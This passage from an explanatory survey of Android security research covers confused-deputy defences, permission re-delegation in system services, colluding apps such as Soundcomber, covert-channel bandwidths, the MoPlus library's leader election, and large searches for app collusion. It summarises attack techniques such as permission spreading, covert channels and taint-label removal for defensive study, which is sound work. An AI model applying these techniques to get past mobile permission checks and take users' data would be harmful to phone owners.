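At about the same time, *Quire*, by Dietz, Shekhar and colleagues, took a different approach to the same problem. It modifies Android so that each message between apps carries a record of the chain of apps behind it. In their example, a malicious app without location permission asks a trusted map app for the phone's position. The map app passes the request and the record to the phone's location service, which checks both apps and refuses because the malicious one lacks the permission.

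By default, Quire gives the same result as IPC Inspection, since every app in the chain must have the permission. But Quire also lets the app in the middle act on its own authority by leaving its caller out of the record, so the location service receives a record listing only the map app. With this option, ZXing could have asked the user and then scanned a barcode for Beer Cloud without Beer Cloud needing the camera permission.

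An app gains no extra permissions by lying about who called it. Adding a name to the record can only reduce what the request is allowed to do, and if the app leaves a name out, the request is still limited to the app's own permissions.

Dietz and colleagues found that keeping the record added 70 microseconds to one message between apps, a 21 per cent slowdown when the message did no other work. For a chain of 10 apps, the total came to about a millisecond, which a user would not notice.

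Dietz and colleagues argued that IPC Inspection gives an honest deputy no way to offer a safe version of a dangerous function. Felt and colleagues objected that Quire does not force developers to comply. Developers had to recompile their apps to use it, and in the prototype they also had to mark each function that should receive the record. A developer could also have an app act on its own authority without properly checking the request, which would recreate the original vulnerability. Felt's objection is credible because even Android's own developers overlooked open components in the Settings app. But the Beer Cloud case shows that a rule with no exceptions would push developers to request permissions their apps don't need.

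Neither design addresses two apps that cooperate deliberately. Dietz and colleagues gave the example of one app with location access and another with internet access, and left such pairs to systems that control where data goes.

### Re-delegation inside Android itself

Later research found the same weakness in the system services that apps call to use the phone's functions. Android has more than 100 of these services, and they often call one another. When an app calls one service and that service calls another, the second usually identifies only the first as its caller. If the first service checks its callers less strictly than the second, an ordinary app can use it to obtain something the second would have refused.

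Gorski's 2020 doctoral dissertation, *Semi-Automated Evaluation of Access Control Enforcement in the Android Platform*, describes ARF (Android Re-Delegation Finder), a tool for finding such cases. ARF maps the calls between services and compares the permission checks at each step. On Android 8.1, it found 15,483 paths on which the first service checked less than the last.

That was too many to review by hand, so Gorski reduced the number in stages. A long path can be unsafe only if at least one of its steps is, so he began with single steps, which left 2,816. He spent about 92 hours reviewing these by hand and used what he learned to write rules that removed the harmless ones automatically. Only 490 paths then needed close examination, including longer paths built on the unsafe steps. Of these, 170 were vulnerable.

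The 170 paths began at 86 different functions, because several paths could start from the same one. The headline count of 86 vulnerable functions needs some qualification:

- Fourteen were missing a check of their own and did not expose another service's powers, so they were not cases of re-delegation.
- Fifty-five let an app keep the phone awake without the required permission. An app could drain the battery this way, but Android classes that permission as normal and grants it without asking.
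- Nineteen did something else, and two of these also appear among the 55. They included functions that changed system settings, revealed whether the phone had a screen lock, disrupted use of the phone, or exposed one user's information to another user of the same device.

Gorski confirmed the 170 paths by reading the code, but he did not build working attacks and was still discussing the findings with Google when he wrote. The paths are therefore less certain than the 15 vulnerabilities of 2011, for which working attacks existed. The evidence is firmer in a related study, *FReD*, in which Gorski, Thorn and colleagues searched for services that gave ordinary apps access to protected files. On three devices running Android 10, they found 12 confused deputies, which led to five entries of moderate severity in the public catalogue of security flaws.

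IPC Inspection would probably not have prevented these cases. The 2011 prototype delivered messages from the system itself without reducing any app's permissions, on the assumption that the system was trustworthy.

### What Android adopted

Android does not appear to have adopted IPC Inspection. Its published documentation describes no rule that reduces an app's permissions when it receives a message, and in 2020 Gorski still described Android's permissions as mostly static. Google fixed individual vulnerabilities and advised developers to avoid creating new ones. In its developer guidance, *Security tips*, Google warns against exposing data that an app can reach only because of its own permissions, and refers readers to the 2011 paper. Preventing re-delegation is therefore left to developers, who Felt and colleagues argued have little reason to do it.

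Web browsers had already gone further for location. By 2011, Firefox, Safari and Chrome asked users for permission again when one website ran inside another, even if the user had granted it to the embedded site. This stopped a malicious page from loading a trusted site out of sight and using its location access. Felt and colleagues wanted browsers to extend this protection to cameras and other devices.

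The closest Android mechanism arrived with Android 12. Android Developers' *AttributionSource* describes a record of the apps through which protected data will pass. If a speech recogniser uses the microphone for another app, the recogniser's developer can attach that app to the request. Android then checks that every app in the chain has permission before releasing the data. The app in the middle has to build this chain itself, whereas Quire's design records it automatically unless that app chooses to leave its caller out. According to a code note preserved in OmniROM's *Switch media fw permissions checks to AttributionSource*, Android applies its usual checks if the recogniser's developer does nothing.

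Android 16 added a protection that does not depend on developers, though it covers a narrower problem. In an intent redirection attack, a malicious app hides one intent inside another and gets a trusted app to launch it, which can open a component that the attacker could not reach directly. Android Developers' *Intent redirection* describes the new protection as on by default, though developers can switch it off where it interferes with legitimate uses. InfoQ (2025) reported that most apps should need no changes. The protection only concerns which components an app can be tricked into opening, so an organiser app that answers contact lookups from any app would still answer them.

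## Two apps that split a theft: Soundcomber and the defences against it

IPC Inspection and Quire do not address the case in which both apps are dishonest. Soundcomber is an example, a pair of Android apps that work together to steal credit card numbers from phone calls. Schlegel, Zhang and colleagues (2011) built it as a proof of concept and tested it in a laboratory. Security researchers regarded such attacks as theoretical for some years, until Blasco and colleagues found colluding code in published apps.

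### Two ordinary permission lists

The first app poses as something that needs the microphone, such as a voice dialler or a voice memo recorder. It asks for permission to record audio and to read the phone's state, which tells it when a call begins. The second app, called Deliverer, asks for internet access and can pose as almost anything. Kirin's rule against secretly recording calls would have stopped a single app with all three permissions, but it passes both of these apps because neither holds all three.

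Schlegel and colleagues deliberately kept Soundcomber's list of permissions short. Android had a permission that reveals the number the user is dialling, but requesting it might have made the app look suspicious, so Soundcomber instead works out whom the user has called from the recorded greeting.

The user has to install both apps. The researchers suggested that the first could advertise the second or present it as a required helper. The first app could also work alone by having the phone's browser open a web address that contains the stolen digits. This would make the browser a confused deputy, but it would appear on the screen, where the user might notice it.

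### Why a few digits are enough

One minute of recorded speech takes up about 94 kilobytes, and a stolen card number at most 16 bytes, roughly 6,000 times less. Soundcomber therefore processes the recording on the phone:

1. It records the start of each outgoing call.
2. It compares the greeting with those of known bank lines and discards the recording if none matches.
3. For a known bank, it uses a stored map of the phone menu to find the point at which the caller gives a card number.
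4. It recognises the digits in that part of the call and passes them to Deliverer.

Callers may speak the number or type it. Typing was the easier case, because the phone plays a tone in the earpiece for each key and the microphone picks it up faintly.

Sixteen digits amount to about 54 bits, so an attacker can send them over even a very slow covert channel. Schlegel and colleagues passed messages between the two apps through locks on a shared file and through the phone's vibration setting, volume setting and screen state. Only the screen channel needed a further permission, which lets an app keep the phone awake.

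### How well it worked

In tests with 20 recorded calls to five financial hotlines, Soundcomber identified the right hotline in 55 per cent, the wrong one in 5 per cent and missed the other 40 per cent. It misidentified none of 20 simulated ordinary conversations as a bank call. It recovered 85 per cent of typed card numbers and 55 per cent of spoken ones without an error. Many of the other numbers had only one wrong or missing digit, which an attacker could often correct using the card number's check digit.

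Both stages have to succeed. If their errors are independent, Soundcomber would capture about 47 per cent of typed numbers (0.55 × 0.85) and 30 per cent of spoken ones (0.55 × 0.55) from calls to the banks it knows. These estimates are rough. Only three people supplied the speech, following a script on simulated calls because the researchers did not want them to ring real banks repeatedly, and the phone ran Android 1.6. A thief with many infected phones would not need a high success rate on each one.

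Two antivirus apps for Android did not report Soundcomber, even while it was recording audio and uploading data.

### Why checking one app at a time must fail

Soundcomber's two apps evade Kirin because of what Kirin examines, and a better list of rules would not help. Suppose a rule forbids a set of permissions Z. An install-time check rejects app A only if A holds all of Z:

reject A if Z ⊆ P(A)

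An attacker divides Z between two apps, and both pass because neither has the whole set. This works against any rule that forbids a combination of two or more permissions. The reviewer could forbid smaller sets, such as audio recording together with the phone's state, but the attacker could divide those too. Only forbidding single permissions would prevent this, and then no voice dialler could use the microphone.

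Orthacker, Teufl and colleagues (2012), in *Android Security Permissions*, called this technique permission spreading and showed that it also gets past a reviewer who reads an app's code. They wrote two demonstration apps. One could pass as a navigation tool and had permission for precise location, and it shared the phone's position with other apps. The other could pass as a simple Twitter app and had internet access. It fetched the position from the first app and posted it to a Twitter account.

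Someone who inspects the first app finds no code that sends data anywhere. All the malicious code is in the second app, which doesn't have permission to read the location. The second app wouldn't need internet access either if a third app sent the data for it.

Orthacker and colleagues assumed a user who could read a permission list critically and understand what a combination implied. Even this user never sees the dangerous combination, because each installation screen lists only one app's permissions. They also considered how an attacker might get both apps onto one phone. A developer could sell a game and its extra levels as separate apps, or an employee could add the data-sharing part to an app that is already popular.

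They also built an app to detect this kind of sharing. It watched for new connections to the background services of other apps and notified the user, but it could only narrow down which app had connected. It missed short connections and one way of calling a service.

### How much the channels carry

Marforio, Ritzdorf and colleagues (2012), in *Analysis of the Communication between Colluding Applications on Modern Smartphones*, measured how fast colluding apps could communicate. They built ten covert channels and six open ones, which use features meant for sharing data, such as files and broadcast messages. They tested the channels on a Nexus One and a Samsung Galaxy S.

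The open channels ran at about 2,000 to 340,000 bits per second, and the covert ones at less than one to more than 4,000. The fastest covert channel sent ordinary Android messages but encoded the data in the type of message instead of its contents. In the slowest, one app made the processor work harder and the other detected the effect.

The table gives the time needed to send a card number and a minute of raw audio at some of the measured rates. Each time is the data size divided by the rate, and leaves out the time the apps need to synchronise. The rates from Marforio and colleagues were measured on the Nexus One.

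| Channel | Measured by | Bits per second | Card number (54 bits) | One minute of audio (94 KB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local socket (open) | Marforio and colleagues | 340,000 | under 1 millisecond | 2 seconds |
| Type of message | Marforio and colleagues | 3,351 | 0.02 seconds | 4 minutes |
| File locks | Schlegel and colleagues | 685 | 0.1 seconds | 18 minutes |
| Vibration setting | Schlegel and colleagues | 87 | 0.6 seconds | 2.4 hours |
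| Screen state | Schlegel and colleagues | 5.29 | 10 seconds | 39 hours |
| Processor timing | Marforio and colleagues | 3.70 | 15 seconds | 56 hours |

Most covert channels are too slow to send recordings but fast enough to send a card number. Synchronising the two apps can take longer than sending the data, and the three slowest channels needed 7 to 79 seconds to set up. That delay hardly matters to an attacker who can wait until the phone is idle.

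The two studies' results agree where they overlap. Marforio and colleagues rebuilt the vibration channel and measured 51 bits per second on one phone and 91 on the other, compared with 87 in the Soundcomber tests.

They also built a channel that needs no second app. An installed app varied the processor load, and a web page open in the browser measured how quickly its own calculations ran. The channel carried 1.29 bits per second on the Nexus One, enough to send a card number in about 42 seconds. The web page had no permissions on the phone, and a review of every installed app would not have covered it.

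### Labelling the data

Another possible defence is taint tracking of private data. TaintDroid, a research version of Android built by Enck and others, labels contacts, location and similar data and warns the user when any of it leaves the phone. Marforio and colleagues found that it caught transfers through files in internal storage and through broadcast messages, but missed the other open channels they examined. Some of these failures came from limits of the prototype, such as not following data through parts of Android written in a different programming language.

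Covert channels are a more basic problem. A label moves when a program copies a value. When one app changes the vibration setting and another notices the change, the second app builds a new value from what it observed, and that value has no label. A malicious app can use the same trick internally to remove a label before it sends anything, and the researchers did this at up to about 27 million bits per second.

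### A monitor for the whole phone

*XManDroid* (Bugiel, Davi and colleagues, 2011) moved the check from individual apps to the links between them. It adds a monitor to Android's middleware, the system software between the apps and the Linux kernel, which already handles messages between apps. The monitor keeps a graph of the apps and their links, like the one drawn earlier to bound effective authority. It records only links that apps have used, which matters because nearly any two apps could communicate. Bugiel and colleagues estimated that if the same rules applied at installation to every possible link, each of their 50 test apps would conflict with 27 of the others on average.

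When an app tries to contact another, Android first makes its usual permission check. If the request passes, the monitor works out whether the new link would complete a path that a rule forbids. It then refuses the request, or allows it and adds the link to the graph. For a forbidden set Z, two apps A and B match the pattern for collusion if they have a path between them and

Z ⊄ P(A), Z ⊄ P(B), but Z ⊆ P(A) ∪ P(B)

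With Z = {contacts, internet}, the organiser and the weather app match, so the monitor would block a message between them even though Android's ordinary check had allowed it.

If a rule covers indirect links, the link the monitor blocks can depend on which apps communicate first. If the organiser has already contacted the torch app, the monitor blocks the torch app's first message to the weather app. If the torch app contacts the weather app first, the monitor instead blocks its link with the organiser.

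Almost every app uses Android's own services, so a graph that showed Android as a single node would connect nearly all apps to one another. Bugiel and colleagues therefore gave each system service and shared database its own node. The monitor also records which app wrote each value. If Soundcomber changes the volume and Deliverer tries to read it, Deliverer receives an empty answer. Bugiel and colleagues acknowledged that the empty answer itself conveys one bit.

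The 2011 version could not monitor communication between apps through files, file locks or network connections, because the Linux kernel handles those. *Towards Taming Privilege-Escalation Attacks on Android* (Bugiel, Davi and colleagues, 2012) added a second monitor in the kernel. The kernel has no record of which Android permissions an app holds, so it passes any decision its own rules don't settle to the middleware. The new version also labels each intent with the identity of the app that created it, so it can reconstruct the chain of apps behind a request. Because the system attaches the labels, a colluding app cannot leave its partner out of the chain, as it could in Quire.

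### Attacks stopped and apps broken

XManDroid stopped all seven attacks in its 2011 test. Three relied on vulnerable deputies and four on collusion, including an imitation of Soundcomber. The 2012 version stopped every published attack that the researchers reproduced, including a file-based covert channel and Soundcomber's channels through system settings.

These results depend on the rules the researchers wrote. Their 2012 rule on recording calls covered every kind of link between two apps, but the rules that kept location, contacts and text messages away from apps with internet access covered only direct messages between apps. Two apps that passed contacts through the volume setting would not have broken any of the rules as tested. The researchers could have written broader rules, but they would have risked more false alarms.

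In a 2011 test for false alarms, 20 students installed and used 50 popular apps. The monitor denied 98 of 3,824 requests, or 2.6 per cent. Every denial was a mistake, and the students noticed the effects. One replacement home screen caused 29 of the 33 wrong denials between apps, because it held many permissions and had to contact other apps to start them. Most of the rest came from the system settings database.

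Bugiel and colleagues repeated the test in 2012 with 25 users and 50 apps, and were surprised to get no false alarms. They had added an exception that let any app start another with a message containing no data, which is all a home screen needs. The earlier test had also run without the filter that withholds individual values. They also found that popular apps seldom contacted one another directly, apart from home screens and apps with a "share" button.

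That last observation fits poorly with the random sample that Felt and colleagues examined, in which cooperation between apps was common. The results may differ partly because Felt and colleagues counted what apps were built to do, while the 2012 test recorded what 25 people happened to use. If a user shared a contact from the organiser through an independent email app, the monitor would detect an app with access to contacts sending a message to an app with internet access, which its rule forbids. It could not detect that the user had asked for this. Bugiel and colleagues acknowledged the difficulty and warned that a refusal can crash an app, since developers don't expect Android to refuse a request their app has permission to make.

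### The channels that stayed open

The exception for home screens left a gap, because colluding apps can use messages without data as a covert channel. Marforio and colleagues also tested the extended XManDroid against their own collection of channels. It blocked every open channel except the system log, and they thought it could be adapted to cover that too. It missed three covert channels, which used free disk space, processor frequency and processor timing.

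The fastest of the three carried about 13 bits per second, so the monitor substantially limited what colluding apps could steal. At that rate, a minute of audio takes about 16 hours to send, but a card number takes about four seconds. Marforio and colleagues also objected that XManDroid needs a new check for each newly discovered channel, and that it blocks harmless data along with private data because it doesn't examine what the apps are sending.

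Some of the remaining channels are hard to close. Apps that share a processor affect each other's speed, and preventing that would mean running one app at a time or slowing the phone. Marforio and colleagues suggested giving most apps a less precise clock and reserving the exact time for apps, such as games, that have a special permission. Their timing channel depended on differences of about 6 milliseconds, which a coarser clock would hide.

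Schlegel and colleagues modified Android to give every recording app silence while the user was calling a number on a protected list, such as a bank's. Because the data was protected at its source, this stopped Soundcomber, whatever channel the malware might have used. It delayed the start of a protected call by about 4 milliseconds. The approach works because people call their bank only occasionally and seldom need to record the call. Marforio and colleagues pointed out that it would not work for location, which is always sensitive, so a phone that applied the same rule would never give any app the user's location.

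## Searching real apps for collusion: the MoPlus library and the DIALDroid study

Soundcomber was a laboratory demonstration and did not show whether anyone used collusion against real phone owners. In the mid-2010s, two groups of researchers looked for it, one among about 50,000 Android apps and the other among about 110,000. The first group found MoPlus, a library whose copies in different apps worked together. The second found more than 20,000 suspicious pairs of apps but could not tell whether anyone had designed them to collude.

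### The search that found MoPlus

Blasco, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of App Collusion Potential Using Logic Programming*, describe the method of the smaller search. They used 50,174 apps that the security company McAfee had collected between 2012 and 2016 and sorted into malicious, potentially unwanted and clean. For each app, a program listed the protected resources the app could use, the channels through which it could send something to another app, and the channels through which it could receive something. Logical rules then combined the lists. The rule for stealing information was:

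A can read private data, and A can send to B, and B can send data off the phone → A and B have collusion potential

The rule finds only potential collusion. The imaginary organiser and weather app would match it if they shared a channel, whether their developers had planned a theft or a useful feature. When the researchers tested the rules on 11 apps they had written themselves, the rules caught every colluding group but also flagged eight cases of harmless cooperation.

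Applied unchanged to 50,000 real apps, the rules would have flagged far too many. Up to 40 per cent of the apps could read and write the phone's shared storage, and the program did not record which files they used, so it would have treated any two of them as linked. Blasco and colleagues therefore left out shared storage, along with hundreds of types of intent. Only Android itself can send some of these, and others go to well-known apps such as Facebook and Dropbox. The rest are everyday requests such as "view this" or "send this", for which the phone usually asks the user to choose the receiving app.

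After this filtering, at least three-quarters of the apps in each of McAfee's groups showed no collusion potential for contacts, text messages or account details. The researchers then read code by hand, paying particular attention to settings files. Android keeps an app's settings private by default, so a developer who lets other apps read them has probably done so on purpose. The most heavily used of these shared files came from five code libraries, including MoPlus, from the Chinese company Baidu.

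### How the copies of MoPlus chose one app to act

Blasco and colleagues announced the discovery in 2016. They found the library in 5,056 installation packages, which belonged to only 20 apps because every version of an app has its own package. Seven of the 20 had Baidu's name in their identifiers. The researchers expected the true number of apps to be higher, and two games they later used as examples of MoPlus apps are not on the list of 20.

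Security researchers had known since November 2015 that MoPlus contained a backdoor, which opened a small web server on the phone and accepted commands from outside. An operator could use it to get the phone's location and identifying number, add contacts and, on phones whose owners had removed Android's restrictions, install apps silently. Blasco and colleagues discovered that copies of the library on the same phone also coordinated with each other.

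The library's author had a practical problem. Because a library has only its host app's permissions, a copy of MoPlus inside an app with few permissions could carry out few commands. The copies got round this in four steps:

1. Each copy checked that its app had the minimum it needed, including eight permissions such as internet access and reading the phone's state. If anything was missing, the copy gave itself a score of zero.
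2. Otherwise it worked out a higher score. Being able to write to the contact list raised the score, and coming preinstalled as part of the phone's system raised it further.
3. It saved the score in a settings file that other apps could read.
4. It read the scores of all the other copies and sent a start message to the app with the highest one.

Only that app then opened the web server. If a search app scored 100, a map app 10 and a third app 0, the search app would take the commands for all three. Distributed systems engineers call this procedure leader election.

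Most researchers had been looking for pairs like Soundcomber's, in which one app reads private data and another sends it out. The MoPlus copies passed each other only a score and a start message, and the app that did the harm already held every permission it used. The operator therefore gained only the powers of the best-placed app on the phone, not the combined permissions of all of them. A tool that tracks private data from app to app would have found no such transfer between the copies. A scanner that knew the library could have caught each app separately, because coordination made MoPlus more effective without hiding it.

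The developers of the host apps may not have known about this, since they had only added a library. Android's stricter rules for apps written for Android 9 or later have since blocked the method the copies used.

### A library can pool permissions without any message

Copies of a library built into several apps can pool their data without communicating on the phone. Taylor, Beresford and Martinovic (2017) pointed out in *Intra-Library Collusion* that each copy can send what it collects to the library company's server, which can combine the data.

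Suppose the organiser can read contacts, the weather app can read location, and both contain the same advertising library. The two copies of the library send the address book and the phone's location to the same server. If both also send something that identifies the phone, the server can link the data to one person. The earlier model links apps that can communicate on the phone, so it would not link these two. Blasco and colleagues did not count communication through an outside server as collusion because it happens off the device, although the result for the phone's owner is much the same.

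To measure how many phones were exposed, Taylor and colleagues examined 14,976 Android apps with more than a million downloads each. They worked out which permissions each library could use in each app, then compared the results with lists of the apps installed on 30,444 phones, whose owners had volunteered the information to a research project.

On 57.6 per cent of the phones, at least one library could reach more kinds of protected data across its host apps than in any single one of them. On about a fifth of the phones, three or more libraries could. The library gained one extra permission in 69.2 per cent of cases and two or more in the rest. Facebook's library accounted for 31.3 per cent of the cases, and the advertising library MoPub for 21.8 per cent. For a set of 11,774 apps that existed in both periods, the share of phones affected rose from 46.2 to 56.8 per cent in about two and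 a half years.

These figures measure the opportunity to combine data. Taylor and colleagues said they had no evidence that any named library combined data in this way, and outsiders cannot see what happens on a company's server. When they took several advertising libraries apart, they found that the libraries routinely sent location and the names of nearby Wi-Fi networks with each ad request. They also assumed that every app had all the permissions it listed. This overstated the exposure on phones with run-time prompts, though about 60 per cent of the apps did not yet use those prompts. Leaving out less popular apps understated the exposure.

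This arrangement is also much easier for an attacker than Soundcomber's, which would have required persuading the same person to install two particular apps. App developers distribute a popular library in their own apps, so many phones have several apps that contain it.

### How DIALDroid matches senders to receivers

The largest search for app pairs appeared in 2017 in *Collusive Data Leak and More*. Bosu, Liu and colleagues built a tool called DIALDroid and ran it on 110,150 apps, of which 100,206 were among the most downloaded in Google's store in June 2015 and 9,944 came from a public collection of malware.

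DIALDroid examines intents through static analysis, which means that it reads an app's code without running it. It processes each app once:

1. It takes the app's permissions from the manifest, along with the kinds of intent the app says it will accept.
2. It finds the places in the code where the app sends an intent, and works out how the app addresses it.
3. It checks whether private data, such as the phone's location, can flow into an outgoing intent.
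4. It checks whether the contents of an incoming intent can flow to an outlet such as a file, a log, a website or a text message.

DIALDroid stores the results in a database and matches senders to receivers. An intent that names its recipient is easy to match. For one that names only an action, DIALDroid applies the same three tests as Android, comparing the intent's action, category and data type with what each receiver has declared. If the sender put private data into the intent and the receiver passes it to an outlet, Bosu and colleagues call the pair a collusive data leak. If the receiver lacks the permission for that data, they call it privilege escalation, and a pair can be both.

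This design avoids most of the computation needed to compare apps in pairs. A set of 110,150 apps contains about 6.07 billion pairs (110,150 × 110,149 ÷ 2). An earlier tool, ApkCombiner, merged two apps into one so that ordinary single-app analysis could examine them together. Blasco and colleagues put the average merger time at three minutes, so the mergers alone would take one computer roughly 35,000 years.

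DIALDroid took 6,340 hours of computing time to read all the apps, an average of about three and a half minutes each, and then matched them in 82 minutes. The matching was quick because it ignored every intent that carried no private data, and only 3,372 apps, about 3 per cent, put private data into an outgoing intent. Bosu and colleagues also computed all the possible links for 1,000 randomly chosen apps and found 21.8 million, of which about 0.57 per cent could carry private data. Their conference slides give this share as 0.034 per cent and don't explain the difference.

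DIALDroid traded some accuracy for speed. It timed out on 5.7 per cent of the apps after 20 minutes, and for another 10.7 per cent it used a less precise analysis that can raise false alarms. It also skipped any intent whose address it could not determine.

### Accuracy on test apps

Bosu and colleagues compared DIALDroid with two competing tools on 21 pairs of small apps from public test collections. Precision is the share of reported leaks that are real, and recall is the share of real leaks that a tool reports.

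| Tool | Real leaks found | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIALDroid | 22 | 0 | 100% | 91.2% |
| COVERT | 11 | 323 | 3.3% | 45.8% |
| IccTA with ApkCombiner | 3 | 0 | 100% | 12.5% |

DIALDroid missed two of the 24 leaks, so its recall should strictly be 91.7 per cent. IccTA with ApkCombiner had perfect precision, but this means little because the combination failed on most of the pairs.

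DIALDroid did less well at recognising privilege escalation, reporting five of the nine test pairs that involved it. It missed cases in which the data passed through an intermediate component with the same permissions as the sender. The test apps were also small and written specifically to test analysis tools, and real apps are less tidy. Bosu and colleagues checked 10 of the real pairs by hand and found that in five, the receiving app had declared that it would accept kinds of data its code could not handle. On a phone, such an app might crash or do nothing. Ten pairs are too few for a precise error rate, but the result is well below 100 per cent precision.

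### The 23,495 pairs

For the apps from Google's store, Bosu and colleagues divided the suspicious pairs by what the receiver could do with the data.

| What the receiving app could do | Sending apps | Receiving apps | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain data it had no permission for, and pass it to an outlet | 33 | 1,792 | 16,712 |
| Pass data to an outlet that it already had permission to read | 21 | 1,040 | 6,783 |
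| Obtain data it had no permission for, without passing it on | 62 | 44,514 | 1,032,321 |

In a total of 23,495 pairs, the receiver passed the data on. In their slides, Bosu and colleagues call these "colluding pairs" and trace them to 54 apps. That figure adds the group of 33 senders to the group of 21, which counts 20 apps twice. The pairs come from 34 different senders, an average of about 690 each.

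A prayer-times app shows how one sender can produce so many flagged pairs. It reads the phone's location and puts it into a "send this text" intent, the kind many apps use for a share button. DIALDroid found 1,540 apps that might accept such an intent and flagged 878 of them. One was an app that displays acupuncture points, which could write the location to a file. Nothing suggests that the two developers had heard of each other. An app can be flagged because it accepts shared text and another app happens to share something private that way.

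Across the collection, 97 per cent of the leaks ended in a settings file or a log. Both are on the phone, and in the Android versions current at the time an app could read only its own log entries. When Bosu and colleagues counted only data that could leave the phone by a website connection or a text message, 344 of the 23,495 pairs remained, about 1.5 per cent. Even these can be harmless. In one pair, an app for paraglider pilots put the phone's location in a text message and a second app, which offers cheap texting, sent it, which some pilots may want.

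The researchers found no store app that sent private data in an intent naming the receiving app. They concluded that future work should concentrate on intents without a named recipient. The result is also evidence against deliberate collusion. A developer who controls both apps has good reason to name the receiving app, because the phone then delivers the data without offering the user a choice of app, and no other app can intercept it.

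Some weak evidence points the other way. Malware made up 9 per cent of the collection but started 52 per cent of the data leaks, which Bosu and colleagues took as a sign that malware actively seeks out and passes on private data. Blasco and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own collection, but attributed it more simply to malware asking for more permissions and containing more advertising libraries.

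The researchers also looked for senders and receivers from the same developer, where deliberate cooperation is most likely. They found 200 such links, all of which gave the receiver location data it had no permission for. In 194, the data was only the name of the country. The other six links, between three pairs of apps, gave a specific location. In one pair, a price-comparison app could pass the phone's position to a shopping-advice app from the same company, though DIALDroid did not find the second app sending it anywhere.

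### What static analysis leaves out

DIALDroid reports a pair of apps when the code of one contains a route for private data to reach the other. The analysis doesn't show whether anyone had both apps. If each were on one phone in a thousand, and people chose them independently, both would be on one phone in a million. The analysis also doesn't show whether the route was ever used, or whether the user chose the receiving app from a menu. Bosu and colleagues wrote that inferring a developer's real intention was extremely challenging, and that the same flow could come from malice or poor programming. They argued that accidental leaks still put users' data at risk, and advised developers to name the recipient whenever an intent carries private data.

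### Telling collusion from cooperation

Counting real cases of collusion requires a way to separate them from ordinary cooperation. Asavoae, Blasco and colleagues (2018), in *Distinguishing between malicious app collusion and benign app collaboration*, looked for app features that a computer could use to tell them apart. They compared Amazon's shopping app, which lets users post products to Facebook, with eight packages that contained MoPlus.

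Most of the features did not help distinguish colluding apps from ordinary ones. Both groups check which other apps are on the phone, though ordinary apps do it to adjust a menu and colluding apps do it to find their partners. The researchers had expected colluding apps to share code, since the same people would have written them, but the Amazon and Facebook apps scored higher for similarity than most pairs of MoPlus apps. Both groups also used tools that disguise code from human readers.

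Permissions gave a slightly clearer signal. When Facebook was paired with one of three Amazon apps, the code used 10 to 18 per cent of the permissions the two apps declared, compared with 17 to 29 per cent for pairs of MoPlus apps. The ranges overlap, and the difference contradicts one of the researchers' expectations, that malicious developers would request more permissions than they needed.

The most useful difference was in what developers told users. Amazon's store page says customers can share products through Facebook, while the descriptions of the MoPlus apps mention no connection with other apps. A dishonest developer could add such a sentence, but that would reveal the link to reviewers. Asavoae and colleagues also thought that what an app shows on screen, such as a standard "share" icon, could separate the two groups, but they found no tool that could assess this.

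Code analysis can determine, at least roughly, whether the user triggered a message between apps. Elish, Cai and colleagues (2020) used this as one factor in rating the risk of app pairs in *Identifying Mobile Inter-App Communication Risks*. They searched 7,251 apps from Google's store and found 197 pairs in which one app addressed the other by name. A pair received the highest rating if the sender passed on private data without any tap or typing by the user, and an unprotected part of the receiver then performed a sensitive operation such as using the network. The same flow after a tap received a medium rating. They rated 19.7 per cent of the pairs, about 39, as risky.

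Rules based only on permissions, like those in XManDroid, gave about four times as many warnings for the same 197 pairs. Elish and colleagues describe the extra warnings as false. That is plausible, but they had no confirmed cases of collusion to check against, so they could not show how many real cases either method would catch. An attacker could also arrange for the message to go out whenever the user taps some unrelated button.

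A lack of confirmed cases held back all this work. A program that learns to recognise collusion needs many examples, but in 2018 Asavoae and colleagues knew of only one set of colluding apps in real use, the MoPlus apps.

### Rare, or hard to see?

Asavoae and colleagues wrote that the share of colluding apps was close to zero, as far as anyone knew. One explanation is that attackers had little need for collusion. Blasco and colleagues noted that persuading users to grant one app more permissions usually works quite well, whereas collusion requires getting at least two apps onto the same phone. Collusion would be worth the extra effort only once stores and antivirus software became much better at catching single malicious apps, and they expected that to happen.

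The other explanation is that the searches left out most of the places where collusion might occur. DIALDroid analyzed only intents. Blasco and colleagues also covered shared settings files, but dropped shared storage because too many apps used it. In 2019, researchers found popular SDKs passing data between apps through shared storage. Neither search covered the covert channels that Schlegel and Marforio had measured, or data that apps combine on a server. Both relied mainly on reading code, which can miss instructions that an app downloads later. Even MoPlus was not well hidden, since its backdoor was public knowledge before anyone noticed the coordination.

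The evidence supports a narrow version of the first explanation. If collusion through intents had been common among popular Android apps around 2015, a search of 100,000 of them should have found at least one convincing case of an app sending private data to a named partner, but it found none. The searches provide little evidence about other channels. The shared-library figures also suggest why the classic two-app theft might be rare even if pooling data is not. A company with a library in many apps already has access to their combined permissions, so it doesn't need to build its own pair of apps.

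Asavoae and colleagues proposed changing Android so that every app must declare all the ways it communicates with other apps and all the internet addresses it may contact. Reviewers could then see when two apps report to the same server. The declarations would not reveal a covert channel, such as signals sent through the volume setting, because the developers would have no reason to declare it.

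## Hidden channels in popular apps: shared storage in 2019 and local ports in 2025

Earlier searches for collusion had mostly left out shared storage. In *50 Ways to Leak Your Data*, Reardon, Feal and colleagues (2019) found that SDKs from two companies used it to bypass a permission. They ran apps, recorded what each one sent over the internet, and looked for private data that the app had no permission to read, rather than starting from a list of possible channels.

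### How the team caught the apps

The researchers collected 252,864 versions of 88,113 popular apps from Google's store and ran them on phones with a modified Android 6 that logged what each app did. They treated every version in the same way:

1. A program tapped and swiped at random in the app for ten minutes while the phone recorded the files it opened and the data it sent, including much of the encrypted traffic.
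2. The researchers searched the traffic for values they already knew, such as the phone's location and identifying numbers. They also undid disguises, since some SDKs scrambled the data before sending it.
3. They set aside every transmission by an app that held the matching permission.
4. They grouped the rest by type of data and destination, because one SDK usually accounted for a whole group. They then took apart one app from each group to see how it had obtained the data.
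5. They picked a distinctive piece of text from the code responsible, such as a file name or an error message, and searched all the apps for it.

For each method, the study therefore reports how many apps the researchers saw sending data without permission and how many contain the code. Some apps in the second group may never run the code, or may have the permission anyway.

| Data obtained | How the app got it | Apps observed | Apps containing the code |
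|---|---|---|---|
| IMEI, the phone's permanent serial number | A file that another app had left in shared storage | 13 | 159 |
| The phone's own network address | A direct request to the Linux kernel | 42 | 12,408 |
| The Wi-Fi router's network address | An unprotected system file, or a question to the router itself | 5 | 355 |
| Precise location | Coordinates stored inside the user's photos | 1 | 1 |

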